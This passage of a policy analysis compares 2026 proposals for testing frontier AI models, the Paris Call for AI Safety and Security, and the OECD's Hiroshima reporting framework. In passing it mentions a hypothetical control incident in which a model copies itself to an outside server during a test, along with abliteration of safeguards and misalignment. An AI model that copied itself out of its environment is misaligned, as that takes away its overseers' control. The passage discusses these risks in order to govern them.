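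Altman told leaders at Evian not to cede their responsibilities to labs like OpenAI. Under OpenAI's plan, a lab could still release a model after CAISI advised against it.

Hassabis's plan would be voluntary at first but could become the strictest of the three. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the United States. The body could also coordinate a slowdown among the leading developers if the danger were serious enough. Fortune (2026) called the idea politically astute, since the Trump administration has repeatedly said it does not want to license AI. But a compulsory test would in effect be a licence, and Trump's order does not authorise one, so Congress would probably have to legislate. A joint slowdown might need legislation too, because competitors who agree to hold back products can break antitrust law. Hassabis did not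 discuss this, although OpenAI asked for "legal certainty" so that developers could share threat intelligence and testing methods.

### Who writes the tests, and who pays for them

Hassabis wants developers to advise on the first tests. Later the new body would write its own tests and keep them secret, so that developers couldn't train models to do well on known questions without making the models any safer. It would update the tests perhaps every quarter. Industry would provide most of the money, because skilled testers and the computing power they need are expensive.

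This would give companies influence through their advice and their money. Google DeepMind would be one of the largest companies under review and presumably one of the largest contributors. As safeguards, Hassabis proposed federal oversight and a board that includes independent experts and open-source representatives. He did not say who would appoint them or whether they would hold a majority.

OpenAI proposes funding CAISI with public money, which would remove one source of influence. Developers would still help CAISI work out how to measure some risks, above all "recursive self-improvement", in which AI speeds up the development of better AI. Khan objected that the government doesn't have to rely on this help, since it could acquire the access and staff to evaluate models itself. She also warned that an agency that keeps revising its standards is always open to influence from whoever has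 the most technical skill. She proposed following the ordinary procedure for federal rules, with public notice, a chance to comment and stated reasons for each change.

OpenAI's yearly audits have a more familiar weakness, because each developer would choose and pay its own auditor. Anthropic discussed this problem, which it called "evaluator shopping", at length. It suggested that a government agency rate evaluators and assign the best ones to developers at random in high-stakes cases. A common fund could pay them so that no evaluator depended on a single client. Anthropic would also like a government agency to learn to do the evaluations itself, which could eventually replace private evaluators.

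Under Anthropic's plan, each developer would still run its own tests and choose its own methods. Evaluators could criticise those methods in public, but two companies' results might remain as hard to compare as they are now. A common set of tests, of the kind Hassabis and OpenAI want, would come closer to the comparable risk assessments that G7 ministers agreed in May to discuss.

### Which models the rules would cover

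Anthropic's rules would apply to a company that trains models with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic) and either earns more than $500 million a year from AI or spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. The EU's AI Act uses the same computing threshold to presume that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk.

The money test spares small companies, but it would also exempt a start-up from the new duties if it earned $100 million, spent $900 million on research and trained a model as capable as Anthropic's best, even though that model could do as much damage. Anthropic conceded that the computation needed to train a dangerous model may fall, and said that a threshold based on capabilities might make sense later.

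Hassabis based coverage on capabilities, so any model that scored high enough on the body's benchmarks would be covered, whoever made it, and models that scored lower would be exempt. The start-up in the example would have to put its first frontier model through review. Hassabis presented the "Frontier Lab" label as prestigious and open to anyone who could earn it, but a small company might mostly see the cost and delay.

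OpenAI said its framework should reduce risk "without locking today's industry structure into law". Khan replied that OpenAI had asserted this protection without designing it. Audits and evaluations would impose a cost on any start-up trying to enter the top tier. The size of that cost would depend on where the threshold sits and who pays, and OpenAI left both open.

Khan also questioned which harms OpenAI counted. Its plan covers catastrophic risks such as weapons and loss of control, but leaves out privacy, discrimination and fraud. She found the choice defensible, because the risks it covers are the catastrophic ones, and also convenient, because rules on the omitted harms impose steady compliance costs on a company that sells products. Anthropic's testing rules are similarly narrow, but the company would leave states free to regulate everything else.

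OpenAI wants Congress to override state laws on catastrophic risks as soon as the company's proposed federal framework for the same risks is in place. Lehane argued that a patchwork of laws takes money away from safety, especially at small companies. A single set of rules would also save OpenAI money. Khan was concerned that Congress could cancel a state law in a day, while CAISI might need years to develop the tests that would replace it.

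### Protecting the models themselves

Anthropic made the fullest proposal on AI security in the narrow sense. It would require developers to defend their whole development environment against outsiders and insiders, test those defences regularly and report to a government agency the kinds of weakness they found. OpenAI would require protection for unreleased model weights. Hassabis listed strong internal cybersecurity among the practices that leading developers would be "encouraged" to adopt. None of them specified how capable an attacker the defences must withstand, so a standards body would still have to decide this, and the decision would affect cost more than any other.

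Anthropic also wants a channel for reporting distillation attacks, in which someone trains a copycat model on a better model's answers. The public-interest argument is that a copy may lack the original's safeguards. The copy also competes with the original at a fraction of the development cost, so a security rule here would directly protect the original developer's revenue.

### Other countries and China

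In the *Financial Times*, Altman called for "a US-led international forum". Government representatives and independent experts would sit on the forum, which would make the technology available to countries and companies that took part and followed the rules. He cited aviation safety, international financial standards and the International Atomic Energy Agency as precedents, and said the forum could protect against commercial pressures that lead to unsafe racing.

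SiliconANGLE raised the problem of enforcement. Inspectors can examine an aircraft or an enrichment plant, but outsiders see little of how a company trains a model in a data centre. Altman's condition on access does not solve this, because withholding models would punish a customer country that broke the rules but do little to an American developer that did the same.

Amodei offered other governments more independence. His coalition of democracies would coordinate safety rules, share chips and intelligence, and leave each member "full authority over its own affairs". Members would still have to help deny chips to adversaries and reject AI-powered repression. Hassabis gave other countries no part in the first stage. He hoped that an American body would lead to an international consensus and that everyone would have access to the benefits.

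Compatible rules would help governments learn from each other and let a company satisfy many regulators with one set of tests. If those tests began in Washington, American companies would have had the earliest say in them. Lehane was open about the commercial side, writing that a federal testing framework would help build "a US-led democratic AI stack", meaning the chips, models and services that other countries would use. In a commentary published by Brookings, analysts called the companies' offer to the G7 "obviously self-serving" but still worth taking up. According to SiliconANGLE, their condition was that any agreement be enforceable.

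Amodei went furthest on China. He wants democracies to share advanced chips and chipmaking equipment among themselves and withhold them from adversaries, and he credited US export controls on China with much of America's lead in AI. These restrictions would also hold back some of Anthropic's competitors. Amodei replied that AI should not be treated as a matter of trade policy at all, because it may soon be the main source of military power. He was open to admitting countries that later met the coalition's standards, and ideally the whole world would join.

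OpenAI also asked for stronger export controls and the closing of loopholes, to protect "America's compute advantage". This request is in tension with Altman's use of the atomic energy agency as a precedent, since both the United States and the Soviet Union belonged to it.

Hassabis would apply the same test to a Chinese model as to an American one. This would be hard to enforce for an open-weight model. American cloud companies could refuse to host a model that had not passed, but anyone could still download the weights from a foreign website.

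### Microsoft, Meta and the smaller developers

Microsoft signed a CAISI testing agreement in May and attended the August review, so it has accepted voluntary testing in practice. That does not commit it to a compulsory pass or to an agency with the power to block, and its views on the three plans are less clear than its actions.

Meta joined the process later than other companies. *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'* (Hale, 2026) reported that on 24 June the White House was publicly urging Meta to submit models, as OpenAI, Google and others were already doing. Meta took part in the August review, but this did not commit it to submitting models.

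The clearest argument against testing models themselves came from Arthur Mensch of Mistral in November 2023, when EU lawmakers were deciding whether to regulate general-purpose models. In a statement that the programmer Simon Willison reproduced on his blog, Mensch compared a model to a programming language. Criminals write malware in the language C, he argued, and governments ban the malware rather than regulate C. On this view, the law should deal with uses, and a company that only supplies the model should have no special duties. The public-interest argument is that regulating a general tool would burden its many good uses. Mistral makes general-purpose models, so it would also have avoided the cost of complying.

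The comparison has become weaker since then, because Anthropic's Mythos models can find large numbers of flaws in a hospital's software, which a programming language cannot do by itself. Mensch's statement is also three years old, so it does not show what Mistral thinks of the 2026 plans.

By 2026 Mistral's public argument was mostly about dependence on the United States. The company had warned for two years that the US government could switch off American models, and the June order gave it a sales argument, according to The Next Web's *Mistral spent two years warning the US could switch off its rivals*.

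Aidan Gomez of Cohere made a similar case. He told Fortune (2026) that "centralized dependence on a single entity is a structural risk". He later said in the French Tech Journal that he had told attendees at the Evian lunch that several democracies, not just the United States, should hold the top positions in AI. Cohere sells models to governments and companies that want control over their own systems, so it would profit if they took his advice. His argument also counts against any plan that makes access depend on a body led by one country, although he did not direct it at the testing plans.

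Cohere told the White House in 2025 that general academic benchmarks reveal little about how a model will perform on an assembly line or in a local bank. It wanted assessments fitted to each customer's needs. This was an argument about usefulness, and a bank that tests a model's accuracy in financial analysis will not learn whether the model can help someone make a weapon. The submission therefore does not reject common safety tests, but it suggests that Cohere would not have put them first.

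Developers of open-weight models have more at stake in pre-release testing than anyone else. A company that runs its model on its own servers can correct a fault later or withdraw the model, as Anthropic did in June. Once people have downloaded a model's weights, the developer cannot recall them and it is too late for an agency to restrict access, so a check before release is more valuable to the public. The order's approach, which gives selected partners early access, is also a poor fit for developers who want to give everyone the model at once. Hassabis would give open-source representatives places on his board, while the White House largely left such developers out when it previewed its framework.

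## What did companies promise in the Paris Call, and who stayed out?

On 9 November 2026, five months after Evian, several of the companies that had asked governments for common rules joined some of those governments in signing the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. Frontier developers committed to disclose what their models can do and to build ways to shut them down. They also promised to support third-party evaluation, but with so many conditions that a developer could keep the promise without changing anything. The US and Chinese governments did not sign, and neither did Google or Meta.

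President Macron hosted the meeting at the Élysée Palace on the opening day of the Paris Peace Forum, an annual conference on international cooperation. About 50 people took part in person or by video. They included Altman, Amodei, Microsoft's president Brad Smith and the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, according to Stanciuc. Macron said afterwards that he had obtained commitments "from everyone" (translated) on three priorities. Open Magazine's *Macron Sets Out Three AI Safety Priorities* listed them as independent public assessments of advanced models, faster alerts about serious incidents, and accountability for developers. "Everyone" was an exaggeration, because the US government did not sign, although Bessent took part. The signed text is also more cautious than Macron's summary.

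The signatories used "AI security" in the broad sense. They named misuse in cyberattacks and in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, as well as growing autonomy, misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developer did not intend) and loss of control.

### A common framework for evaluation

In the first part, policy makers, researchers and developers committed to establishing a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks. It would build on existing frameworks and use shared technical standards and testing methods. This goes further than what G7 ministers agreed in May, which was only to discuss whether companies' risk assessments could be compared, and companies have now signed up too. The signatories did not decide who would write the framework, but they recognised that the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science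 could help make results comparable.

The signatories also agreed to publish the "non-sensitive findings" of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a public repository. A small government that cannot afford its own testing institute could then look up how two models did on the same test. But the text does not define "sensitive". A developer has good reason to withhold the details of a test in which its model helped to design a pathogen, but it could also apply the label to a result that would embarrass it just before a product launch. The text also leaves open what the repository will contain, listing test protocols, benchmarking tools, risk assessments and stress-test results as things it "could encompass".

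### What developers committed to and what they only recognised

The second part covers each actor's responsibility according to its role. It opens with what looks like the declaration's strongest promise. All signatories committed to ensure "strict compliance" with rigorous safety standards that "competent national authorities" establish or recognise, with oversight by those authorities and independent third-party evaluation.

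How much this promise adds depends on the country. In France, Finland and the Netherlands, the EU's AI Act already requires developers of the most capable models to evaluate them and report serious incidents. In the United States, where Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft have their headquarters, federal review before release is voluntary and the White House keeps the framework secret. American developers therefore have few federal standards to comply with, and the US government, which could set them, did not sign the Call.

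The clauses addressed to "developers of frontier models" use verbs of very different strength, as the full text published by Government.nl shows.

| Developers' verb | Subject | Limits in the wording |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "Commit to" | Disclosing capabilities, limitations and known risks | No recipient or date |
| "Commit to" | Supporting evaluation by qualified independent evaluators | "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk"; "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements" |
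| "Commit to" | Mechanisms to shut models down, including during training and internal use | Only operations "within their control" |
| "Are committed to working on" | A governance structure with defined responsibilities, adequate resources and independent oversight | Work towards it is enough |
| "Recognize the importance" | Continuous risk management, real-time monitoring for new capabilities, internal red-teaming (simulated attacks by testers), and reporting lines that protect researchers | No promise to do any of these |
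| "Acknowledge" | The risk that people remove or get round a model's safeguards | Any response should preserve the benefits of open-weight models |

**Disclosure.** The promise to disclose known risks is not qualified by "where appropriate". *Pariser KI-Erklärung* (2026), a briefing for businesses by the German IT company ctsd, described it as a duty to tell governments and the public, but the clause doesn't mention either group. A company that told a few officials about a risk a year after releasing the model would still comply with the wording. The promise also covers only *known* risks, and a company may not know about a risk it never tests for.

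Under the clause on outside evaluation, the developer decides whether to grant access, because nobody else has the task of judging its reasons for refusing. If a government testing institute asked for three weeks with an unreleased model, the developer could refuse without breaching the clause by saying that access was not appropriate, that the risk was too small to justify it, that the institute was not qualified, or that the developer had never given anyone such access before.

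The phrase "existing practices and arrangements" probably narrows the promise most, because it defines it by what a company already does. Microsoft can cite the testing agreement it signed with the US government's CAISI in May, but a signatory without such an agreement can say it has no existing practice to continue.

There are good reasons for some of these conditions. Each outside team with deep access to an unreleased model gives someone another way they might steal it, and a modest image generator does not need the same scrutiny as a model that can find flaws in a power grid's software. But the drafters could have dealt with both problems more precisely, for example by requiring secure testing facilities and setting a capability threshold. A few lines earlier, the joint promise by all signatories includes independent evaluation without these conditions. A developer that wants to refuse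 access will cite the narrower clause, which is addressed to developers.

The developers' clearest promise was to have a mechanism for shutting down their models, including during training and internal use, when a model has no customers and outsiders may not know that it exists. For Anthropic, these earlier stages are the more significant part of the promise, because the company had already shown in June that it could switch off models that customers were using. However, the developers did not agree on any circumstances in which they would have to use the mechanism.

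The phrase "within their control" also excludes stolen copies and any downloaded open-weight model. This matters for Mistral and Black Forest Labs, which release open-weight models, and for Hugging Face, which runs the main website for sharing them.

In the text, developers acknowledged the risk of *abliteration*, a way of removing safeguards by editing a model's weights so that it stops refusing harmful requests. They also acknowledged the importance of addressing this risk, but agreed on no steps to do so. A stronger clause could have hurt companies whose business depends on open weights, as well as researchers, who need access to weights to study how safeguards fail.

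The clause on internal governance is oddly worded. Developers recognise the importance that governance "must mandate" monitoring, red-teaming and other measures, which is a weaker promise than "must" suggests. A reader who skims the clause could easily mistake it for an obligation.

Governments also used weak language for their own commitment, saying only that they "recognize the need" for laws that make clear who is accountable for large-scale damage, including damage across borders. These laws are meant to protect the people affected and give AI companies legal certainty "for their economic development". The governments did not say whether a developer should pay for harm that a customer causes with the developer's model, which is what a court would most need to know.

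### Incident reporting and early warning

In the third part, all three groups committed to information sharing, reporting and early warning systems. They called rapid alert systems "essential" and wanted to build them on existing arrangements, including those for cybersecurity. They would share information about serious cyber incidents, "AI control incidents" and early signs of serious harm. For instance, if a developer found that a model had copied itself to an outside server during a test, a quick alert would let other companies check their own models for the same behaviour.

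The detailed wording is much more tentative. The signatories recognised the value of strengthening existing reporting arrangements, and of exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help and what it might cover. No company has to report any particular incident, and there is no deadline for reporting. The October chair's statement had already called for a coordinated approach among G7 members. The Paris text extends this approach to reports from companies to governments and between companies, which matters because a developer will usually learn of a control failure first.

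Governments made one firm promise in this part: to offer whistleblowers secure and confidential channels for raising concerns about systemic risks, without fear of legal or professional retaliation. A government can set up these channels by itself, but protecting whistleblowers from dismissal takes employment law that binds their employers. The developers did not promise in this clause to refrain from retaliation. Because the United States did not sign, the declaration creates no new American channel for staff at OpenAI or Anthropic.

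### What the declaration lacks

Stanciuc reported that the text contains no shared risk limits, and the full wording confirms this. The signatories did not agree on any level of capability or danger at which they would stop training a model or hold back its release. They also set no deadlines. They wrote of "urgency" and of "timely" information, but set no date for the common framework, the repository or a next meeting. The text includes no penalty for breaking a promise and no procedure for removing a company from the list.

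The declaration has "security" in its title but no specific requirement to protect model weights. It does not address theft, dishonest employees or spies. It mentions "cyber" as a kind of misuse and a kind of incident, and mentions weights only in the passage on open-weight models. Several of the same companies had promised at the Seoul summit in 2024 to invest in protecting unreleased weights. The Paris signatories cite Seoul as groundwork, so they may have thought the point settled. They could also argue that "rigorous safety standards" would include protecting weights. Even so, the text gives standards bodies no guidance on how well a developer should guard its weights.

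The signatories also left "frontier model" undefined. Synthesia makes AI video presenters and Black Forest Labs is known for image generators, so either could say the clauses for frontier developers do not apply to it. The common framework would then have to settle the matter.

### The signatories

The first official list and the latest one differ in every category.

| | First list, 9 November | Latest list, 10 November |
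| --- | --- | --- |
| Governments | Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands, Norway | The same six plus Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom |
| Companies | OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Cohere, Hugging Face, Synthesia, Domyn, Black Forest Labs, Sakana AI | The same companies without Sakana AI |
| Civil society | LawZero, SaferAI, AI Safety Connect, Ifri | None listed |

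The office of the Prime Minister of Canada published the first list and noted that the declaration remained open to new endorsements, which accounts for the three additional governments on the later list from Government.nl. On 10 November ctsd counted eight states, which is consistent with governments joining in stages. The later list gives 9 November as the signing date for all nine.

Japan's status is less certain than the others'. On 11 November, Ziegler (2026) reported in *Japans Premierministerin fordert mehr KI‑Sicherheit, stimmt internationelen Regeln aber nicht zu* that Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi had called for better regulation of AI at the meeting but had not signed. Ziegler may have relied on the first list. The Dutch list is stronger evidence because it is an official record from a signatory, but confirmation from the Japanese government would be better than either.

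Sakana AI, a Japanese company, disappeared from the list when Japan's government joined. Nobody has publicly explained why. It may be a coincidence, a clerical error or a deliberate substitution. Civil society groups are probably missing only because the Dutch page does not list that category.

The wording also changed slightly. In the Canadian version, the signatories see an urgent need for results in transparency, incident reporting and risk management. The French president's office (the Élysée) added "verification" in its *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), and the Dutch text includes it too. Canada appears to have posted its version about an hour before the Élysée did, so the word may have been a late addition. No later clause makes anyone responsible for verification.

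### The absences

Four of the seven G7 governments are on the latest list of signatories. Germany, Italy and the United States are not, although companies from all three countries signed. Nichols (2026), in *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*, reported that Canada had joined alongside developers including the Canadian company Cohere. Seven of the twelve companies at the Evian lunch are on the list. Google DeepMind is not, although Hassabis had asked at the lunch for an international standards effort. Meta, Salesforce and India's Sarvam AI are also missing, as are Elon Musk's xAI and every Chinese developer.

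The missing signatures do not show why Google and Meta stayed out. They might object to a particular clause, prefer to deal with Washington first, or have run out of time. The US government's absence cannot fully explain their decision, because Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft signed anyway. Google and Meta had also signed the Seoul commitments, so they do not refuse all joint promises of this kind.

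The absence of the US government probably matters most for the declaration's effect. The government has the most direct legal power over the leading American developers, and in June it showed it could take their models off the market within days. Without China, the common evaluation framework will start without the makers of the best open-weight models. The shutdown clause would have the least effect on those models anyway.

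Some of the missing parties may still join. When Macron launched an earlier Paris Call, on security in cyberspace, at the same forum in 2018, the United States stayed out, but it joined in 2021. Britain and the United States both declined to sign the declaration of the Paris AI summit in February 2025, but Britain has since moved closer to this kind of text.

### Is a weak joint text better than none?

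CeSIA, the French group that said the Paris Call lacked enforcement, had argued for binding rules in an earlier essay, *Sept chakras et zéro contrainte pour l'IA*, which called voluntary principles "doomed to be neglected, circumvented or ignored" (translated). It wanted an AI agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which sets nuclear safety standards and sends inspectors. The new agency would set common red lines, meaning things that no developer may do, and check that developers respect them. CeSIA conceded that data centres differ from nuclear plants, but argued that some methods of control and verification could carry over. Altman has also used the IAEA as a precedent for his forum, but the text his company signed in Paris has neither red lines nor inspectors.

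In its defence, a joint text with companies gives governments a base for later rules. A legislator who wants to require shutdown mechanisms can point out that OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft have already agreed to build them, which makes it harder for those companies to call the idea unworkable. The promise on disclosure could help a regulator or a court in a similar way. Stricter wording might also have left Macron with fewer signatures. Some people who work on AI safety evidently found the text worth supporting, since the first list of signatories includes LawZero, computer scientist Yoshua Bengio's research organisation, and SaferAI, which works on risk management.

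This argument is convincing for the clauses with firm verbs. It works less well for outside evaluation, because later rules could include the conditions as well as the promise. If a standards body copied the phrase about "existing practices", companies could argue that they only have to do what they were already doing in 2026. CeSIA's objection is strongest here and on risk limits, where the declaration gives legislators nothing to build on.

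### Plans since 9 November

Apart from the longer list of governments, the main follow-up so far is Britain's plan to take international AI standards to the G20 in 2027, according to Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l'IA* (2026). Britain is due to chair the G20 that year, and the group includes the G7 members and other large economies, such as China and India. The United States will hold the G7 presidency at the same time, so a signatory that wants to develop the Paris text has a good reason to work through the G20. It could negotiate there with both governments whose absence weakens the declaration. But the G20 works by consensus, so either government could block the stricter limits that CeSIA wants.

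## How does the G7 use what companies report about themselves?

The G7 asks AI developers to report how their safeguards compare with the code of conduct it issued in 2023. The OECD publishes the answers and analyses them for policymakers, and in October 2026 the G7's French chair listed the scheme among the existing work to build on. No official verifies the answers. Several of the companies that answer also advised on the questions, and the question about protecting model weights goes back to a promise that American developers had already made to the White House.

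### The code of conduct of 2023

The Hiroshima AI Process began at the G7 summit in Japan in May 2023, and that October the leaders issued a code of conduct with 11 actions for organisations that develop advanced AI systems. Action 1, on identifying and reducing risks, covers AI security in the broad sense, including the risks that models will help people make weapons or will copy themselves. Under Action 6, which covers security in the narrow sense, developers should "invest in and implement robust security controls", both physical and digital, and guard against dishonest insiders. They should keep model weights in a secure environment with limited access, manage vulnerabilities and review their defences regularly. The security should be appropriate to the risks, but the G7 did not specify which attackers developers should be able to keep out.

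Companies could formally comment on the draft guiding principles in a one-week public survey that the European Commission ran in October 2023. The code's actions closely follow those principles. The G7 did not record in the code who had proposed which sentence.

The wording of one passage, however, can be traced to an earlier document. In July 2023 seven American companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Meta, made voluntary commitments at the White House. They promised an insider threat programme "consistent with protections provided for their most valuable intellectual property and trade secrets". The same phrase appeared three months later in the G7's Action 6. This does not prove that the companies wrote the G7 passage, because the White House had negotiated the commitments with them and the US government could have taken the words to the G7 itself. But in its main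 sentence on insider threats, the G7 asked the leading American developers for something they had already agreed to do.

### How the questionnaire works

In March 2024 G7 ministers decided they wanted a way to monitor who was applying the code, and asked the OECD for help. The OECD's *The G7 Hiroshima AI Process* lists 17 organisations in the task force that advised on the reporting framework. Fourteen were companies or parts of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon's cloud business and Mistral. The other three were a German research centre, a French state laboratory for measurement and testing, and SaferAI, the only campaigning non-profit.

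The OECD then tested a draft with 20 organisations from ten countries between July and September 2024, according to the British government's *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima artificial intelligence process* (2024). The organisations included start-ups, universities and firms that sell AI auditing, as well as large developers. The final version opened in February 2025 with 39 questions in seven sections.

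A company that wants to take part goes through these steps, under the rules that the OECD published:

1. It confirms that it is based in an eligible country, meaning a member of the OECD or the Global Partnership on AI, or one that has adopted the OECD's recommendation on AI. China is none of these, so developers based there cannot report.
2. It answers every question and attests that the answers are true to the best of its knowledge.
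3. OECD staff check the company's location, look for blank answers and make sure that the links work. They do not assess the substance.
4. The OECD publishes the whole report and lists the company under a "HAIP Brand" with its logo. The listing does not certify that the company complies with the code.
5. The company reports again within 12 months.

The OECD can remove a company that gave false information or acted against its own report. Since its staff do not look for either, removal would depend on a journalist, a rival or an employee bringing evidence. The OECD may also ask for supporting information that it will not publish. This could matter a great deal for security, because companies have good reason to keep the details from attackers, but the rules do not require the OECD to ask.

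The OECD asks about AI security in the narrow sense in one item with five parts. The first four cover how a company assesses cyber risks, how it restricts access to model weights and other valuable assets, how it handles vulnerabilities, and how often it reviews its defences. The fifth is whether the company has a programme for detecting insider threats, which it can answer with "yes".

### Who has reported

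Nineteen organisations reported in the first round in April 2025, and six more followed by the end of that year. On 2 October 2026 the OECD published 31 reports under version 2.0 of the framework, and four small organisations had added theirs by 19 November. The table shows the status of the main Western developers on the OECD's list.

| Developer | On the task force | First version | Pledged in May 2026 to use version 2.0 | Version 2.0 |
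| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | Yes | April 2025 | Yes | October 2026 |
| Microsoft | Yes | April 2025 | Yes | October 2026 |
| Anthropic | Yes | April 2025 | No | October 2026 |
| Google | Yes | April 2025 | Yes (probably) | October 2026 (probably) |
| Amazon | Yes | October 2025 | Yes | None |
| Cohere | No | None | Yes | October 2026 |
| Mistral | Yes | None | Yes | None |
| Meta | Yes | None | No | None |
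| xAI | No | None | No | None |

Google appears to have made a pledge and filed a second report, but both are inferred from unnamed entries. The alphabetical list of pledges has one unnamed entry, between Fujitsu and H Company, where Google would appear. The 2026 report is listed as American with no company name, as is Google's 2025 report.

Meta and Mistral helped with the OECD's questionnaire, but neither has answered it. Amazon submitted its report six months after the deadline, although CADE's *OECD introduces reporting system for G7 Hiroshima AI code of conduct implementation* says it had promised to join the opening round. That report is now more than a year old, so the OECD could delist it, although when the OECD launched version 2.0 it only "invited" organisations to update their reports annually.

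One can infer little about frontier AI from the rise in reporting organizations from 19 to 31. Sixteen of the 31 had reported before. Nine of the 15 newcomers are French, including RATP, which runs the Paris metro, and France held the G7 presidency that year. Cohere is the only newcomer that trains large general-purpose models as its main business. 春夏冬 pointed out that Japan supplied seven reports in each round.

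### What version 2.0 changed, and who wanted it

In the G7 (2025) declaration from Montréal, ministers encouraged the OECD to make it easier to take part in the reporting framework and to help readers understand the published reports. They were thinking largely of AI adoption. They valued the framework for "facilitating user trust", and the same declaration includes many measures to get small businesses to use AI.

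The OECD (2026) tested the new version of the framework with organisations from seven countries and launched it on 28 May at an event TECH7 organised in Paris. Model developers, companies that build applications on someone else's model and companies that only use AI now get questions suited to their role. The new form is quicker to complete, covers AI agents and lets companies refer to tools in an OECD catalogue. On 29 May, G7 ministers called the revised framework "a key multi-stakeholder platform" for bringing approaches to risk assessment and reporting closer together.

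Separating the roles should make the reports easier to compare, since readers no longer have to compare a phone company's answers with those of a company that trains frontier models. But the OECD did not announce any check on whether the answers are true. Its notice on the new reports is blunter than the old rules, stating that the OECD does not "review, screen, verify, or redact" what companies submit.

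More than 50 organisations had pledged at the launch to file a report. About 20 of them were on the list by late November.

### Three answers to the same security question

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each filed a *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* in April 2025. They dealt with the five-part security question very differently. OpenAI and Google answered it in the report itself:

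| What the OECD asked about | OpenAI | Google |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Assessing cyber risks | Continuous assessment, with oversight by a board committee | Google's own Secure AI Framework, and threat intelligence from partners |
| Access to model weights | Only people whose roles require it, in secured infrastructure | Models stay in Google's infrastructure; no rule on who has access |
| Handling vulnerabilities | Scanning, simulated attacks, audits and rewards for people who report flaws | Rewards for people who report flaws |
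| Frequency of review | Continuous, with an independent audit at least once a year | "Routine" evaluations and audits, which can involve outside experts |
| Insider threats | A dedicated team | A dedicated team |

Anthropic answered all five parts with one sentence that referred readers to two sections of its Transparency Hub, a page on its website. It answered most of the other questions the same way.

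OpenAI gave the fullest answer about weights, but much of it repeats the White House commitments of 2023, in which companies promised to treat unreleased weights as core intellectual property and to limit access to people whose jobs required it. OpenAI reported that it treats these weights as "core intellectual property" and grants access only to those "whose roles require it". This may be accurate, but a reader has no way to tell whether OpenAI was describing its practice or repeating its promise.

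Google has some of the world's most experienced security engineers, but its answer would apply almost as well to its email service as to its AI models. The most relevant sentence is in another part of the report, where Google mentions security measures "intended to prevent the exfiltration of model weights" under its separately published Frontier Safety Framework.

Outsiders can confirm a few of these things. The reward programmes and the policies that the companies cite are public. Google reported that its cloud service, Gemini app and office software are certified under ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for managing AI within an organisation to which Google said it had contributed. Customers can ask to see a certificate. OpenAI described its security practices as "aligned with" several recognised frameworks, which is a looser claim than holding a certificate.

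The companies assert the rest without evidence. OpenAI's yearly audit would be good evidence if the company's report identified the auditor and included the findings. None of the three companies disclosed how many people can access the weights, how often simulated attackers got through, or whether the defences would stop a foreign intelligence service. A government official could learn from the reports that OpenAI and Google both have insider threat teams, but not which company would be harder to steal from.

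Anthropic's approach creates a further problem, because the linked page can change. Anthropic last updated the hub in July 2026. The security section it cited in 2025, "Cybersecurity and Insider Threat Safeguards", is now called "Cybersecurity Safeguards" and does not mention an insider threat programme. Three of its eight items concern products or access schemes for customers. Anthropic may well still have the programme, and a page it keeps current has advantages over a report filed once a year. But readers can no longer tell from the answer what the company told the G7 in April 2025.

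Such answers could improve only so much, because the OECD's terms bar companies from including confidential or sensitive information, and a detailed public account of how a developer guards its weights would help someone trying to steal them. A developer could still safely publish its auditor's name, the date of the last audit and the standard the auditor applied.

### What researchers found in the reports

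The OECD did the first analysis itself. *How are AI developers managing risks?* (Perset and Fialho Esposito, 2025) describes what 20 organisations reported in each of the seven areas. The OECD's (2025) headline finding was that leading developers were "taking significant steps" to make their systems more robust and secure. Many had developed more sophisticated ways to test their models, including AI tools and attacks by their own staff. Because the analysis relied on the companies' own accounts, it shows only that they reported taking these steps.

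Researchers at the University of Tokyo interviewed 11 of the participating organisations, mostly Japanese companies, along with four American ones. They also presented a draft system for scoring the reports at a stakeholder meeting in Tokyo. The OECD's *The HAIP reporting framework* reports that several participants objected strongly because they feared that rankings would discourage companies from taking part and lead them to compete over appearances. This worry is reasonable because the scheme is voluntary, though organisations that might score badly could also be expected to raise it.

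The most thorough study, *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), came from outside the OECD. It draws on all 24 reports filed by late November 2025, 110 survey responses, and interviews with developers, civil society groups and people who had designed the framework. It deliberately included organisations that had not reported, which the two earlier studies had left out. Researchers were the largest group among survey respondents who gave an affiliation, so the survey is a better guide to how outsiders see the framework than to how companies use it.

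Bogen and colleagues found that the reports were hard to compare. Thirteen organisations described practices across the whole company, ten mixed these with details of particular models, and one concentrated on its models. The reports ran from 9 to 60 pages. Among frontier developers, Microsoft filed 60 pages, OpenAI 30, Google 28 and Anthropic 10, according to a table published with the study. Length is a poor measure of candour, but readers can't easily compare Microsoft's 60 pages with Anthropic's 10 pages of links, even though both answer the same questionnaire.

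Most organisations also failed to separate what they were already doing from what they planned to do. They described tests and simulated attacks but rarely gave results, such as error rates. Bogen and colleagues partly blamed the questions, many of which took the form "Does your organization do X?" and so invited a general yes. They also noticed that some of the companies under the heaviest public scrutiny gave less detail than others, though they had the staff to give more, and pointed to documents they had already published.

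The study concluded that filling in the form had helped some organisations find gaps, settle who was responsible for what and bring scattered policies together. It recommended keeping the framework, with clearer questions for each role, some numerical measures, and a statement of which parts of a report an outsider had audited, when, and with what result. Version 2.0 took up the idea of separate roles. The OECD's launch notice does not mention the numerical measures or the audit statement.

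### Evidence for governments, or company practice turned into a norm?

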